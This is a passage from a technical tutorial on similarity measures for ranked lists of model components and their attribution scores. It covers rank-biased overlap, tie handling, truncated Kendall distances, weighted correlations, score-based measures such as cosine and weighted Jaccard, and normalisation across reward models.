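Moffat and colleagues' toolkit includes a related measure, rank-biased alignment, that uses a component's rank in both lists. Rank r has weight (1 − p)p^(r−1), and each shared component contributes the geometric mean of its two weights. If the lists agree completely beyond their ends, as before, alignment at p = 0.5 is 0.656 for A–B and 0.661 for A–C, compared with RBO scores of 0.151 and 0.311. Alignment penalises both changes less because a component gets some credit for a high rank in one list even if its rank in the other is low. At p = 0.9 all the pairs score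 above 0.99, so alignment needs a low p to be useful for short lists.

Neither measure uses the scores, so model E still gets a perfect 1 at every p.

### Choosing p

No value of p is correct for every list, and software defaults are a poor guide. PyTerrier's *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*, a module for search research, defaults to 0.99. At that setting, the first ten ranks carry only 27% of the weight, and two unrelated rankings of 65 components would score 0.74 on average. Another Python implementation returns the plain average overlap when the user gives no p. Readers can't interpret a score without knowing its p, and a score computed with an unexamined default may be mostly chance.

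A researcher can reasonably base an initial choice of p on how many components they would examine. If that number is ten, p = 0.9 puts most of the weight on the top ten ranks. If it is two or three, a p between 0.5 and 0.7 is more suitable.

The scores can also be used to choose p. In model A, the first five components supply 44%, 22%, 13%, 9% and 4% of the total. At p = 0.77, the weights RBO gives the first five ranks closely match these shares, at 44%, 21%, 12%, 7% and 5%. But RBO uses the same p for both lists, and no p can match both model A and model E. When two models differ this much in how concentrated their scores are, the choice of p determines which model's scores the weights fit better.

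The chance level sets a practical upper limit on p. For 65 layers, p = 0.98 leaves less than half the scale between unrelated and identical rankings, while p = 0.9 leaves about 85% of it. With tens of thousands of edges, p could be much higher before chance overlap became a problem, but more of the weight would fall on the noisy tail. Reporting results at two or three values of p, each with its chance level, shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of p.

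### Tied ranks

The definition assumes that no two components in a list share a rank. Corsi and Urbano distinguish two meanings of a tie. The items may really be equal, as with two connections that a sparse attention layer leaves inactive, or they may have a true order that the data do not reveal, for instance because of rounding. They describe three variants of RBO, which replace the overlap fraction A_d with different quantities.

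The w-variant, which Webber and colleagues proposed, is for ties in which the items are truly equal. Every item in a tied group takes the group's top rank, so a top-d set can have more than d members. The overlap fraction becomes twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes.

The a-variant handles ties whose order is unknown by averaging the overlap over every possible way of breaking them. This doesn't require listing all the orders. If a tied group covers ranks t to b and the depth d falls inside it, each item in the group is in the top d in a fraction (d − t + 1)/(b − t + 1) of the orders. Multiplying each item's fractions in the two lists, summing over all items and dividing by d gives the average overlap at depth d.

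The b-variant has the same numerator but divides by a smaller number when there are ties, to compensate for the information the ties remove. It replaces d with the product of two square roots, one for each list, each taken of the sum of the items' squared shares.

A small case shows the difference. Suppose one list ranks a first and has b and c tied for second, while the other ranks a, b, c with no ties. The lists agree fully at depths 1 and 3, so only depth 2 is in question:

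| Variant | Calculation at depth 2 | Result | Tied list compared with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 2 · 2 / (3 + 2) | 0.8 | 1 |
| a | (1 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| b | 1.5 / (√1.5 · √2) | 0.866 | 1 |

The last column shows a drawback of the a-variant. A list with ties does not get a perfect score against itself, because two random ways of breaking the ties will often differ.

Corsi and Urbano tested the variants on results from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. Among 9,256 pairs of rankings with ties, the treatment of ties changed RBO by more than 0.01 in about 12% of comparisons. In simulated lists, where on average more than half the items were tied, the figure was about 70%. Breaking ties by document identifier inflated the scores because it put the tied documents in the same order in both lists. A program that leaves tied heads in order of layer and number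 would inflate RBO between component rankings in the same way.

### Uncertainty from ties and truncation together

Averaging RBO over possible orders gives a single estimate but hides how much RBO varies between them. Trying every order is impossible in practice, because a typical TREC ranking has more possible orders than there are atoms in the observable universe. Corsi and Urbano's later paper gives algorithms for finding the orders that produce the lowest and highest RBO.

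They illustrate the result with two lists of six items at p = 0.8, each with some ties. Truncation alone leaves a residual of 0.128. Ties alone allow the extrapolated value to vary by 0.374. With both sources together, RBO could lie between 0.471 and 0.973, a range that the average estimate of 0.688 does not show. Longer lists reduce the uncertainty due to truncation, but the uncertainty due to ties remains at any depth.

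The way RBO handles ties can affect a decision. Corsi and Urbano compared two versions of a search system on 50 queries to check whether the faster version returned almost the same results, meaning an RBO of at least 0.99. When they used the lower bound for truncation and averaged over ties, 44 queries passed, but only 37 passed when they used the lower bound for both.

This later paper also advises against the b-variant, which the earlier one had recommended for some purposes. In the six-item example, the b-variant gives 0.788, well above the average. In another example it gives 0.869, although even the most favourable way of breaking the ties gives only 0.831. The paper recommends reporting the average over orders together with the total range. It also corrects the a-variant, which equals that average only when the two lists have the same length, as complete component rankings always do.

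The full range can overstate the uncertainty, since the extreme orders may be very unlikely. Chládek estimates the distribution of RBO values over the possible orders, so a researcher can report an interval containing, say, 95% of them. The method treats the components' contributions as independent and then discards combinations that no pair of rankings could produce. In tests on 150,000 simulated pairs, it estimated the average closely, but its estimated range was always at least as wide as the true range.

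In component rankings, where ties occur affects RBO more than how many there are. If every component below rank 50 scores exactly zero, these tied components account for less than 0.1% of the weight at p = 0.9, so their order barely affects RBO. At p = 0.98, they account for 15% of the weight.

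## How do Kendall distances work when the lists are cut off?

A Kendall distance counts the pairs of components that two rankings put in opposite orders. Average overlap and RBO respond to order only through the components shared at each depth, so a Kendall distance can detect differences that they miss. But most pairs in a complete ranking involve the tail, where the order is mostly noise, and truncating the ranking leaves the order of some pairs unknown.

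### Complete lists

N components form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If two rankings put C of these pairs in the same order and D in opposite orders, D is the Kendall distance. It is also the number of swaps between neighbours that it takes to turn one ranking into the other. Kendall's tau rescales the count to run from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical):

tau = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

*A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) explains tau in terms of a probability. If a randomly chosen pair has probability s of being in the same order in both lists, tau is 2s − 1. A tau of 0.6 means the rankings agree on 80% of pairs. Unrelated rankings agree on half of the pairs on average, which gives a tau of 0.

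The ten components of the invented example form 45 pairs:

| Comparison | Pairs in opposite order | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| A–B (top five reversed) | 10 | 0.556 |
| A–C (first and sixth swapped) | 9 | 0.600 |
| A–D (fifth and sixth swapped) | 1 | 0.956 |
| A–E (same order, flatter scores) | 0 | 1 |

Tau ranks the models in the same order as RBO, but it gives no extra weight to the top of the list. Swapping the first and second components changes tau as much as swapping the ninth and tenth.

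If some components have equal scores, the usual choice is tau-b, which Kendall introduced in 1945. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, writes it in a form equivalent to

tau-b = (C − D) / √(U₁ · U₂)

where U₁ and U₂ are the numbers of pairs that each list leaves untied. Suppose the last five components of model A all scored exactly zero. Ten pairs would be tied, and tau-b between this list and the original A would be 35/√(35 · 45), or 0.88. The tied list still gets 1 against itself. If every component in a list has the same score, as when EAP runs with a divergence measure, U is zero and tau-b is undefined.

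These distances are practical to compute even for long lists. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs, but algorithms based on sorting can count the disagreements without visiting each pair. *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings* (Bansal and Fernández-Baca, 2008) gives two such algorithms for lists with ties.

### Most pairs are in the tail

Suppose two models have 64 components each. Their top tens are identical, and the other 54 components are in random order. Of the 2,016 pairs, 585 include at least one top-ten component, and the rankings agree on all of these. They agree on about half of the other 1,431 pairs, which are entirely in the tail. The expected tau is therefore 585/2,016, or 0.29, even though the top tens are identical. RBO at p = 0.9 would be at least 0.856.

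With an identical top k and a random tail, the general formula is

expected tau = 1 − (N − k)(N − k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. If the top ten is reversed and the tail is identical, only 45 pairs disagree:

| Components | Same top ten, random tail | Reversed top ten, same tail |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.29 | 0.955 |
| 144 | 0.13 | 0.991 |
| 368 | 0.05 | 0.999 |

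Search researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent if their tau is 0.9 or higher, according to Yilmaz and colleagues. By that rule, every pair in the right-hand column would count as equivalent.

Both errors occur in real data. Vigna ranked about four million pages of English Wikipedia by several measures of importance. The rankings by number of incoming links and by PageRank share 18 of their top 20 pages, but their tau is only 0.75. Among pages with just one or two incoming links, tau is only 0.31, so the low-ranked pages were lowering the overall figure. Two other measures, harmonic centrality and closeness, have a tau of 0.92 but share none of their top 20 pages.

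Yilmaz and colleagues give a smaller example from TREC. They compared the official ranking of search systems with one based on far fewer human judgements. Tau was 0.733 over all systems and 0.955 among the worst ten, but −0.378 among the best ten, which means the two rankings put most pairs of the best systems in opposite order.

### Dropping the components that only one list contains

Computing tau only on the components that appear in both top-k lists discards the most important disagreements. For example, the top fives of A and C share b, c, d and e in the same order, so tau is 1, even though the component that supplies 44% of A's total score is missing from C's top five.

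A missing component still carries information. C's top five contains b but not a, so b must rank above a in C, while A has them the other way round. Fagin and colleagues built their truncated Kendall distance on this kind of inference. It covers every pair of components in the union of the two top-k sets:

| Where the two components appear | Charge |
|---|---|
| Both lists contain both | 0 if the order is the same, 1 if it is opposite |
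| One list contains both, the other only one of them | 0 if the component in both lists ranks higher where both appear, otherwise 1 |
| Each list contains a different one | 1 |
| One list contains both, the other neither | q |

Only the last row requires a choice. If d and e are both missing from the second list, nothing in that list shows which of them ranks higher. The penalty q, between 0 and 1, is the charge for such an undecided pair. (Fagin and colleagues call it p, the letter used for persistence in RBO.)

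For A and C at k = 5, the four shared components are in the same order, so the pairs among them add nothing to the distance. Component a is ahead of all four in A but absent from C, which adds 4. Component f is ahead of all four in C but absent from A, which adds another 4. The pair a and f adds 1, because each list contains only one of them. The distance is therefore 9 for any value of q.

The choice of q does matter for a model whose top five is a, b, c, f, g. Compared with A, this list has f and g in place of d and e. The two lists certainly disagree on the four pairs that combine d or e with f or g. The pairs d–e and f–g are undecided and add q each, so the distance is 4 + 2q.

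### Choosing q and setting the scale

We can interpret q by completing each list with the components it lacks from the other list, placed in any order below the visible ones. At q = 0, the truncated distance equals the smallest Kendall distance between such completions. Fagin and colleagues call this the optimistic approach. At q = 1/2, which they call neutral, it equals the average over all completions, because each undecided pair agrees in half of them. At q = 1, it equals the largest possible distance. For the list a, b, c, f, g, the three distances are 4, 5 and 6.

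Turning the count into a distance between 0 and 1 requires the maximum, which occurs when the two lists have nothing in common. There are then k² pairs with one component from each list, each costing 1. Each list also has k(k − 1)/2 pairs that are undecided in the other, each costing q. The maximum is therefore

k² + qk(k − 1)

At k = 5 this is 25 for q = 0, 35 for q = 1/2 and 45 for q = 1.

| Comparison with A at k = 5 | Distance | Scaled, q = 0 | Scaled, q = 1/2 | Scaled, q = 1 |
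|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.222 |
| C | 9 | 0.360 | 0.257 | 0.200 |
| D | 1 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c, f, g | 4 + 2q | 0.160 | 0.143 | 0.133 |

Models B to E have no undecided pairs with A, but q still changes their scaled distances because it changes the maximum. For the last list, a higher penalty raises the raw distance but lowers the scaled one. A published distance is hard to interpret without knowing q, and papers and software use different values. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019), a paper on ranking game-playing agents, uses 1/2 for tied ranks, while *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) uses 1. The documentation for Ding's R function, *Calculate modified Kendall's tau distance*, gives a default of 0 and warns of a "potential problem" with other values.

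Fagin and colleagues suggest that a reversed list should be about halfway between an identical list and one with no shared members. For large k, the scaled distance of a reversed list approaches 1/(2(1 + q)), which is a half at q = 0, a third at q = 1/2 and a quarter at q = 1, so they favour q = 0 on this criterion. But a researcher who mainly wants to know which heads to examine may consider a reversed top ten much closer to agreement than a disjoint one, and so have reason to prefer a higher q.

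The number of shared components also limits the distance. If the lists share m components, the distance is at least

(k − m)² + q(k − m)(k − m − 1)

and at most

k² − m(m + 1)/2 + q(k − m)(k − m − 1)

Haseeb and Tahir's medical and financial models share seven of their top ten heads. At q = 1/2, the maximum Kendall distance for k = 10 is 145, and two lists that share seven heads can have a distance from 12 to 75, or 0.08 to 0.52 after scaling. The distance is 12 when the shared heads fill the first seven places of both lists in the same order, and 75 when the unshared heads come first in both lists and the shared heads follow in opposite orders. The number of shared heads is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

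*An information measure for comparing top k lists* (2013) objects that the distance is sensitive to both the number of unshared items and q. The first objection matters less for model components, because a head's absence from a top ten is itself a finding. The second applies whenever the lists have many undecided pairs.

### Which versions are metrics

The Kendall distance is a metric on complete lists, but the truncated version is not, because it violates the triangle inequality. For example, the top-two list (a, b) is at distance 1 from (a, c), which is at distance 2 from (c, d). But (a, b) and (c, d) have no items in common, so the distance between them is 4 + 2q, which is more than 3 for any value of q.

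Fagin and colleagues prove that the truncated distance is still a near metric, which means that the distance between two lists is at most a fixed multiple of the total distance along any chain of lists between them. The same multiple works for every k, and their bounds imply that it is at most four at q = 0. The sum of the distances between successive checkpoints therefore limits how far apart the first and last can be, but less tightly than it would with a metric.

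The triangle inequality fails because the distance ignores components outside the two lists being compared. A researcher who knows all N components can include them by treating everything below rank k as tied, as Bansal and Fernández-Baca do. A pair then adds q to the distance if one list ties it and the other does not. The distance therefore grows by q for every pair made up of a component in only one list and a component in neither. If a, b, c and d are the only components, the three distances become 1 + 2q, 2 + 2q and 4 + 2q. The first two add up to at least the third when q is 1/2 or more. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) gives the same general condition for the distance to be a metric.

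At q = 0, this version is not a proper distance between lists of different lengths, because the distance between a ranking's top three and its top ten is zero. In *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances*, Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011) describe the same defect in any distance that always uses the most favourable completion.

Restoring the triangle inequality can change which lists count as closer. With ten components and q = 1/2, the distance from A to C rises from 9 to 13 and from A to D from 1 to 5, while the distance from A to B stays at 10, so C is now farther from A than B is. With more components, the added charges make up most of the distance. For 368 heads and top-ten lists that share seven members, they come to 1,065, compared with at most 75 from the pairs that the original version counts. The distance then mostly reflects the number of unshared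 heads, which Jaccard measures more simply.

### The footrule and constant factors

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each component moves between the two rankings. On the complete lists it is 12 for A–B, 10 for A–C, 2 for A–D and 0 for A–E. For lists cut off after k components, Fagin and colleagues place every missing component at the same rank beyond the cut-off, usually k + 1. The maximum is then k(k + 1), or 30 at k = 5, and the four values happen to stay the same. Unlike the truncated Kendall distance, the truncated footrule is a metric.

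Diaconis and Graham proved in 1977 that on complete lists the footrule is at least the Kendall distance and at most twice it. Fagin and colleagues extend this to top-k lists and show that all their Kendall and footrule versions stay within constant multiples of one another, regardless of k. For example, changing q from 0 to 1/2 raises the unscaled Kendall distance by at most half. They conclude that the choice between these measures matters little.

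That conclusion is enough for their purposes, which include proving that algorithms for merging rankings come close to the best answer. It is less useful for deciding whether a similarity of 0.7 is really higher than one of 0.6. Suppose that in a further model, component a falls from first place to eighth and the seven components below it each move up one. Compared with A, this model has seven pairs in opposite order and a footrule of 14, while model B has ten pairs in opposite order and a footrule of 12. By tau, the new model is more similar to A than B is, at 0.69 against 0.56. One minus the footrule divided by its maximum of 50 gives the opposite result, with 0.72 for the new model and 0.76 for B, even though the distances satisfy the factor-of-two bound in both cases.

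The uncertainty experiment by Fagin and colleagues shows how much the distances can still vary within these constants. On its scale of 0 to 2, knowing the Kendall distance at q = 0 leaves an uncertainty of 0.45 about its value at q = 1/2 and 0.81 about the truncated footrule. A reader could usually guess the footrule's first digit but would know little about its second.

### When the full ranking is available

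A researcher with scores for all N components doesn't need q for missing information. If the list a, b, c, f, g continues with d, e, h, i, j, then d and e are in the same order as in A, and so are f and g. Both undecided pairs add 0, so the distance is exactly 4. With full scores, the measure is the ordinary Kendall distance, restricted to components that reach the top k in at least one model. When N is at least 2k, its maximum is k(2k − 1), the number of pairs in a union of 2k components.

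Truncation is still useful here because it removes the tail. If two rankings of 64 components have identical top tens and randomly ordered tails, truncating them to the top ten leaves only 45 of the 2,016 pairs and gives a distance of 0. The truncated distance also makes the effect of the cut-off less abrupt. Swapping the components at ranks k and k + 1 changes one pair, so the A–D distance is 1 and the A–C distance is 9, whereas Jaccard@5 gives both comparisons the same value.

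However, looking up the missing order can reintroduce some of the noise. Two heads in one model's top ten may rank 200th and 201st in the other, and a new sample of prompts could easily reverse them. So a penalty of 1/2 is sensible for such a pair, even though its order is known. With several prompt samples, a researcher could instead set the penalty to the fraction of samples in which the pair comes out in the opposite order.

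### Giving the top more weight

Truncation leaves every pair inside the top k with equal weight, a point Yilmaz and colleagues criticise. Their alternative, AP correlation, takes its name from average precision, a standard score for search results. It treats one ranking as the reference and checks each component in the other only against the components above it:

τ_ap = (2 / (N − 1)) · Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1, summed over i = 2 to N

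where C(i) is the number of components above rank i that the reference also places above the component at rank i. An error near the top counts for more because it is divided by a smaller number. Swapping ranks r and r + 1 lowers the result by 2/((N − 1)r), so a swap of the first two components costs ten times as much as a swap of the tenth and eleventh.

Yilmaz and colleagues illustrate the need for this with eight items whose correct order is 1 to 8. The rankings 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6 both have a tau of 0.64, but AP correlation is 0.24 for the first, which has errors at the top, and 0.77 for the second, which has errors at the bottom. If errors are spread evenly over the list, the expected value of AP correlation equals tau, so a gap between the two suggests where the disagreements lie. When neither ranking is the reference, researchers usually compute AP correlation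 with each ranking as the reference and average the two values. The measure assumes there are no ties. If the lists have different members, it uses only the shared ones, so on truncated lists it would also miss the loss of component a.

Vigna keeps the form of tau-b but weights each pair by 1/r + 1/s, where r and s are the ranks of its two components:

τ_w = (weight of pairs in the same order − weight of pairs in opposite order) / √(W₁ · W₂)

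Here W₁ and W₂ are the total weights of the untied pairs in each list. The weights depend on a ranking, so Vigna computes the correlation once with each list's ranks and averages the two results. Weighting raises the correlation between the Wikipedia rankings by incoming links and PageRank from 0.75 to 0.95, but lowers the correlation between harmonic centrality and closeness from 0.92 to 0.28.

The result depends heavily on how fast the weights shrink. With logarithmic weights, Vigna's results were almost the same as plain tau. With weights that shrink as the inverse square of the rank, every comparison not involving closeness rounded to 1.00. The 1/r weights fall between the two, but their sum keeps growing with N, so a long enough tail can still affect the result. Giving every component below rank k an infinite rank solves this, because a pair with both members below k then has zero weight.

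In Kumar and Vassilvitskii's scheme (*Generalized Distances between Rankings*, 2010), the researcher sets a penalty δᵢ for swapping the components at ranks i − 1 and i. Each component's weight is the average of these penalties over the places it moved, and each pair that the two lists put in opposite order adds the product of its two weights to the distance. In their example, a, b, c becomes b, c, a, with δ₂ = 1 and δ₃ = 0.5. Component a moves two places, so its weight is the average, 0.75. Components b and c each move one place, so their weights are 1 and 0.5. The pairs a, b and a, c are reversed, so the distance is 0.75 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.5, or 1.125.

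By convention, a component that stays in place has weight 1 wherever it ranks, which calls for care when comparing distances. If swaps are weighted 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down the list, the A–B distance is 3.19 and the A–C distance is 3.86, so C is now farther from A than B is. Nearly all of the A–C distance comes from pairs that include b, c, d or e, none of which moved. The same paper also allows a separate weight for each component, and attribution scores would be an obvious source for these weights.

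### Kendall measures and RBO compared

The truncated Kendall distance can compare lists with different members, but it doesn't meet the other two requirements that Webber and colleagues set for RBO. It gives no extra weight to high ranks, and its value for short lists doesn't bound its value for longer ones. For example, at q = 1/2, the scaled distance for A–D is 0 at k = 4, rises to 0.029 at k = 5 and falls to 0.020 at k = 6. The weighted versions of tau give more weight to high ranks but work only when both lists have the same members.

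On complete lists, the measures differ mainly in how much weight the top receives. The last two columns of this table show the 64 components with identical top tens and a random tail, and a list of 368 heads in which the first head falls to 300th and nothing else changes order:

| Measure | A–B | A–C | A–D | Random tail | First head falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0.556 | 0.600 | 0.956 | 0.29 | 0.991 |
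| AP correlation, both directions | 0.111 | 0.315 | 0.956 | 0.44 | 0.980 |
| Vigna's weighted tau | 0.307 | 0.363 | 0.972 | 0.68 | 0.869 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.738 | 0.797 | 0.987 | at least 0.856 | 0.744 |

RBO runs from 0 to 1 and the other measures from −1 to 1, so values in different rows are not directly comparable. Losing the most important head lowers tau and AP correlation far less than reshuffling the tail does. The same is true of Vigna's measure, though by a smaller margin. Only RBO falls more when that head is lost.

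Vigna considers RBO's rapidly shrinking weights reasonable for very short lists, or when only the first few items matter, but too steep for comparing large rankings as a whole. Many questions about components concern only the first few. For questions about the whole ranking, tau has an advantage over RBO because its average for unrelated lists is 0 at any N.

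## What do measures that use the scores themselves add?

The ten components have the same order in models A and E, so every measure so far treats the two models as identical. Magnitude-aware measures also use the attribution scores themselves, so they can show that E's scores are much flatter. But their results depend on the units of the scores, any rescaling and how signs are treated.

### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

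Cosine similarity treats each model's scores as a vector with one coordinate per component and measures the angle between the two vectors:

cosine = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are component i's scores in the two models. The cosine runs from −1 to 1, or from 0 to 1 if no score is negative. Multiplying all of one model's scores by a positive number changes the length of its vector but not its direction, so the cosine stays the same. Adding a constant to every score changes the direction, so it can change the cosine.

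Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each model's mean score:

Pearson = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / (√Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · √Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Pearson correlation stays the same when either set of scores is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. Research on comparing reward functions relies on this property. The EPIC distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), first removes certain differences that cannot change which behaviour is best. It then computes a Pearson distance, which *STARC* (2023) writes as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) states the invariance for any real multipliers, but multiplying only one of the two variables by a negative number reverses the sign of the correlation.

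Pearson correlation ignores a constant shift in the scores, which can be a drawback for component scores because a score of zero means the component contributes nothing. Subtracting 1.7 from each of E's scores would bring its last component's score to zero. The cosine between A and E would rise from 0.684 to 0.862, but the Pearson correlation would stay at 0.826. In long lists where most scores are near zero, the mean is usually small, so the two measures nearly agree.

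### Weighted Jaccard and score shares

Weighted Jaccard extends the set measure to non-negative scores:

weighted Jaccard = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Weighted Jaccard equals ordinary Jaccard@k when members of the top-k set score 1 and all other components score 0. It is established in text matching, where *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) applies it to passages with weighted words. Rescaling or shifting the scores can change its value. Doubling the scores in one of two identical lists lowers it from 1 to 0.5, and adding the same positive constant to all scores in two different lists moves it towards 1.

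Dividing each score by the model's total gives shares that add up to 1 and removes the effect of rescaling. Two further measures compare these shares directly. Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It is the fraction of the total that would have to move between components to turn one model's shares into the other's. Weighted Jaccard, computed on shares, equals (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), so the two measures always rank pairs of models in the same order of similarity.

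The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model's shares, p and q, with their average, m:

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for models with no active component in common. The better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), becomes infinite if a component has a share in the first model and none in the second, so it is a poor choice for sparse models, where many scores are exactly zero.

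Cosine similarity compresses small differences more than total variation does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares how two circuits' shared connections distribute their attribution across prompt positions. For circuits found under the same input condition, the cosine is 0.981–0.995 and the total variation distance is 0.032–0.066. For circuits from different conditions, the figures are 0.978–0.990 and 0.047–0.074. The cosines are all close to 1 because, for small angles, the cosine falls roughly with the square of the angle.

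### A Kendall distance that uses score gaps

An ordinary Kendall distance charges a reversed pair 1 and any other pair 0, whether the scores are far apart or almost equal. Bhamidipati and Pal (2009), in *Comparing Scores Intended for Ranking*, replace this with a graded charge. They first rescale each list so that its highest score is 1 and its lowest is 0. If d₁ and d₂ are the gaps between the same two items in the two lists, the charge is

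|G(d₁) − G(d₂)|, where G(d) = d − d|d|/2

Suppose two items score 0.7 and 0.4 in one list and 0.6 and 0.5 in the other. Both lists put them in the same order, but the gaps between their scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so the penalty is 0.16. If the gap in the first list were 0.8, the penalty would be 0.385.

The formula comes from search engines, which often add a page's importance score to another score before ranking. The penalty for a pair is the probability that adding the same unknown, uniformly distributed scores to both lists would put the pair in opposite orders in the two lists. Bhamidipati and Pal include a parameter that weights the original scores in this sum. As this weight grows, the distance approaches the ordinary Kendall distance.

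Component scores have no obvious counterpart to these added scores, so the penalty is easier to interpret as a degree of disagreement. Computing it also takes more time. When the paper appeared, there was no known way to avoid visiting every pair. For long lists, Bhamidipati and Pal offer a top-k version that averages over the missing scores.

The initial rescaling removes any positive multiplier and any shift, so it discards some of what makes model E unusual. E's scores become 1, 0.89, 0.78 and so on down to 0, as if its last component contributed nothing.

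A simpler approach is to use the scores as component weights in the distance that Kumar and Vassilvitskii define. If each component's weight is its average score in the two models, the reversed pairs account for 84% of the total pair weight for A–B, 69% for A–C and 0.3% for A–D. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change these percentages. But the result for A–E is still 0, because no pair is reversed.

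### The five models compared

| Measure | A–B | A–C | A–D | A–E | Changes if one model's scores double | Changes if one model's scores shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.355 | 0.353 | 0.998 | 0.684 | no | yes |
| Pearson | −0.012 | −0.015 | 0.997 | 0.826 | no | no |
| Weighted Jaccard on shares | 0.304 | 0.406 | 0.957 | 0.378 | no | yes |
| Total variation distance | 0.533 | 0.422 | 0.022 | 0.451 | no | yes |
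| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.317 | 0.338 | 0.005 | 0.208 | no | yes |
| Score-gap Kendall distance, out of 45 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 0.7 | 6.0 | no | no |

The first three rows are similarities and the last three are distances. All six measures place D very close to A and now separate E from A. They differ on whether C or E is closer to A. Turning A into C moves 42% of the total score and turning A into E moves 45%, so C is slightly closer by weighted Jaccard and total variation. E is closer by cosine, because cosine multiplies scores together and so gives most of the influence to component a, which is still the largest in E but contributes almost nothing in C.

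### When one component decides the result

Component a supplies 44% of A's total score but 72% of the sum of squares that cosine uses. If a still scores 10 in another model but the other nine components have their scores in reverse order, that model's cosine with A is 0.75 and its Pearson correlation is 0.61, which suggests fairly good agreement. But Kendall's tau is −0.6, because 36 of the 45 pairs are in opposite order.

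Both results are correct, but a reader who sees only the cosine may assume the agreement extends beyond one component. Recomputing the cosine without the largest component is an easy check, and here gives 0.11. Weighted Jaccard is less vulnerable because it doesn't square the scores, and its value for the full lists is 0.38. Spearman correlation, which is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, removes the influence of size altogether and gives −0.45. Pearson and Spearman can also disagree on real data, as they do for one of the reward models Nadaf tested.

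### Choosing how to normalise

Normalisation can change which models look alike, though papers often mention it only in passing. Dividing by the total gives a weighted Jaccard of 0.378 for A–E and 0.304 for A–B, so E is closer to A than B is. Dividing by the largest score leaves A–B at 0.304 but lowers A–E to 0.272, so B is closer.

Dividing each score by the maximum makes every value depend on that one score, which may be a noisy estimate. Converting to z-scores, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, turns cosine similarity into Pearson correlation. It also makes every below-average score negative, so weighted Jaccard no longer works.

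Dividing by the total absolute score gives a long tail of small scores too much influence, because positive and negative noise can't cancel once the signs are removed. If 100 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges scored 1 and the rest averaged 0.01 in absolute value from noise alone, the noise would make up 76% of the total. A researcher can limit this by setting scores whose absolute value is below an estimated noise level to zero before dividing.

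Summing scores within larger components also raises agreement. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's answer towards it. They used EAP-IG to score connections in four models, once with low numbers and once with high ones. When they summed the absolute scores by layer and divided by the total, the Pearson correlation between the low-number and high-number layer profiles was above 0.99 in every model. But the Jaccard similarity between the top 5% of individual connections in each condition was only 0.49 to 0.55.

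The two results differ in both the measure and the size of the components, so the gap doesn't show that using scores reveals more agreement. The profiles contain only 28 or 32 numbers, one per layer, and two sets of prompts can rely on different connections from the same layer without changing that layer's share.

### Why reward models have different scales

Normalisation is unavoidable when comparing separately trained reward models. Developers usually train them on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in reward into a probability:

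P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Reward models are fitted to the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the level of the rewards is arbitrary. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the fit to the preference data unchanged. Combining several reward models, for example by taking the lowest reward, makes no sense if each model has its own level, so they added a training penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. Component scores based on the difference between two responses avoid the problem of arbitrary levels, because any amount that a component adds to both rewards cancels out.

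In reward models trained on pairs of responses, the size of the difference between two rewards indicates confidence that one response is better. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability that the response with the higher reward is preferred, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Doubling every reward changes these probabilities but not which response is preferred. How far apart the rewards are depends on the data and the training procedure, so a larger difference in one model than in another doesn't necessarily mean a stronger preference. Reward models trained on ratings instead of pairs take their scale from the ratings.

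For this reason, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, use reward differences only within a model. Across models, they compare accuracy and how often each model prefers one kind of response, neither of which depends on the scale of the rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measurement.

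Component contributions have the same units as the reward, so their size depends on the model's reward scale. If two models' scales differ by a factor of a hundred, roughly the gap between the two that Nadaf tested, weighted Jaccard on the raw contributions is about 0.01 even when each component contributes the same share of the total in both models.

### Positive and negative scores

Cosine and Pearson accept signed scores directly. If component a scored −10 instead of 10 in an otherwise exact copy of model A, the cosine between the two models' scores would be −0.43. Taking absolute values would hide the reversal and give a cosine of 1.

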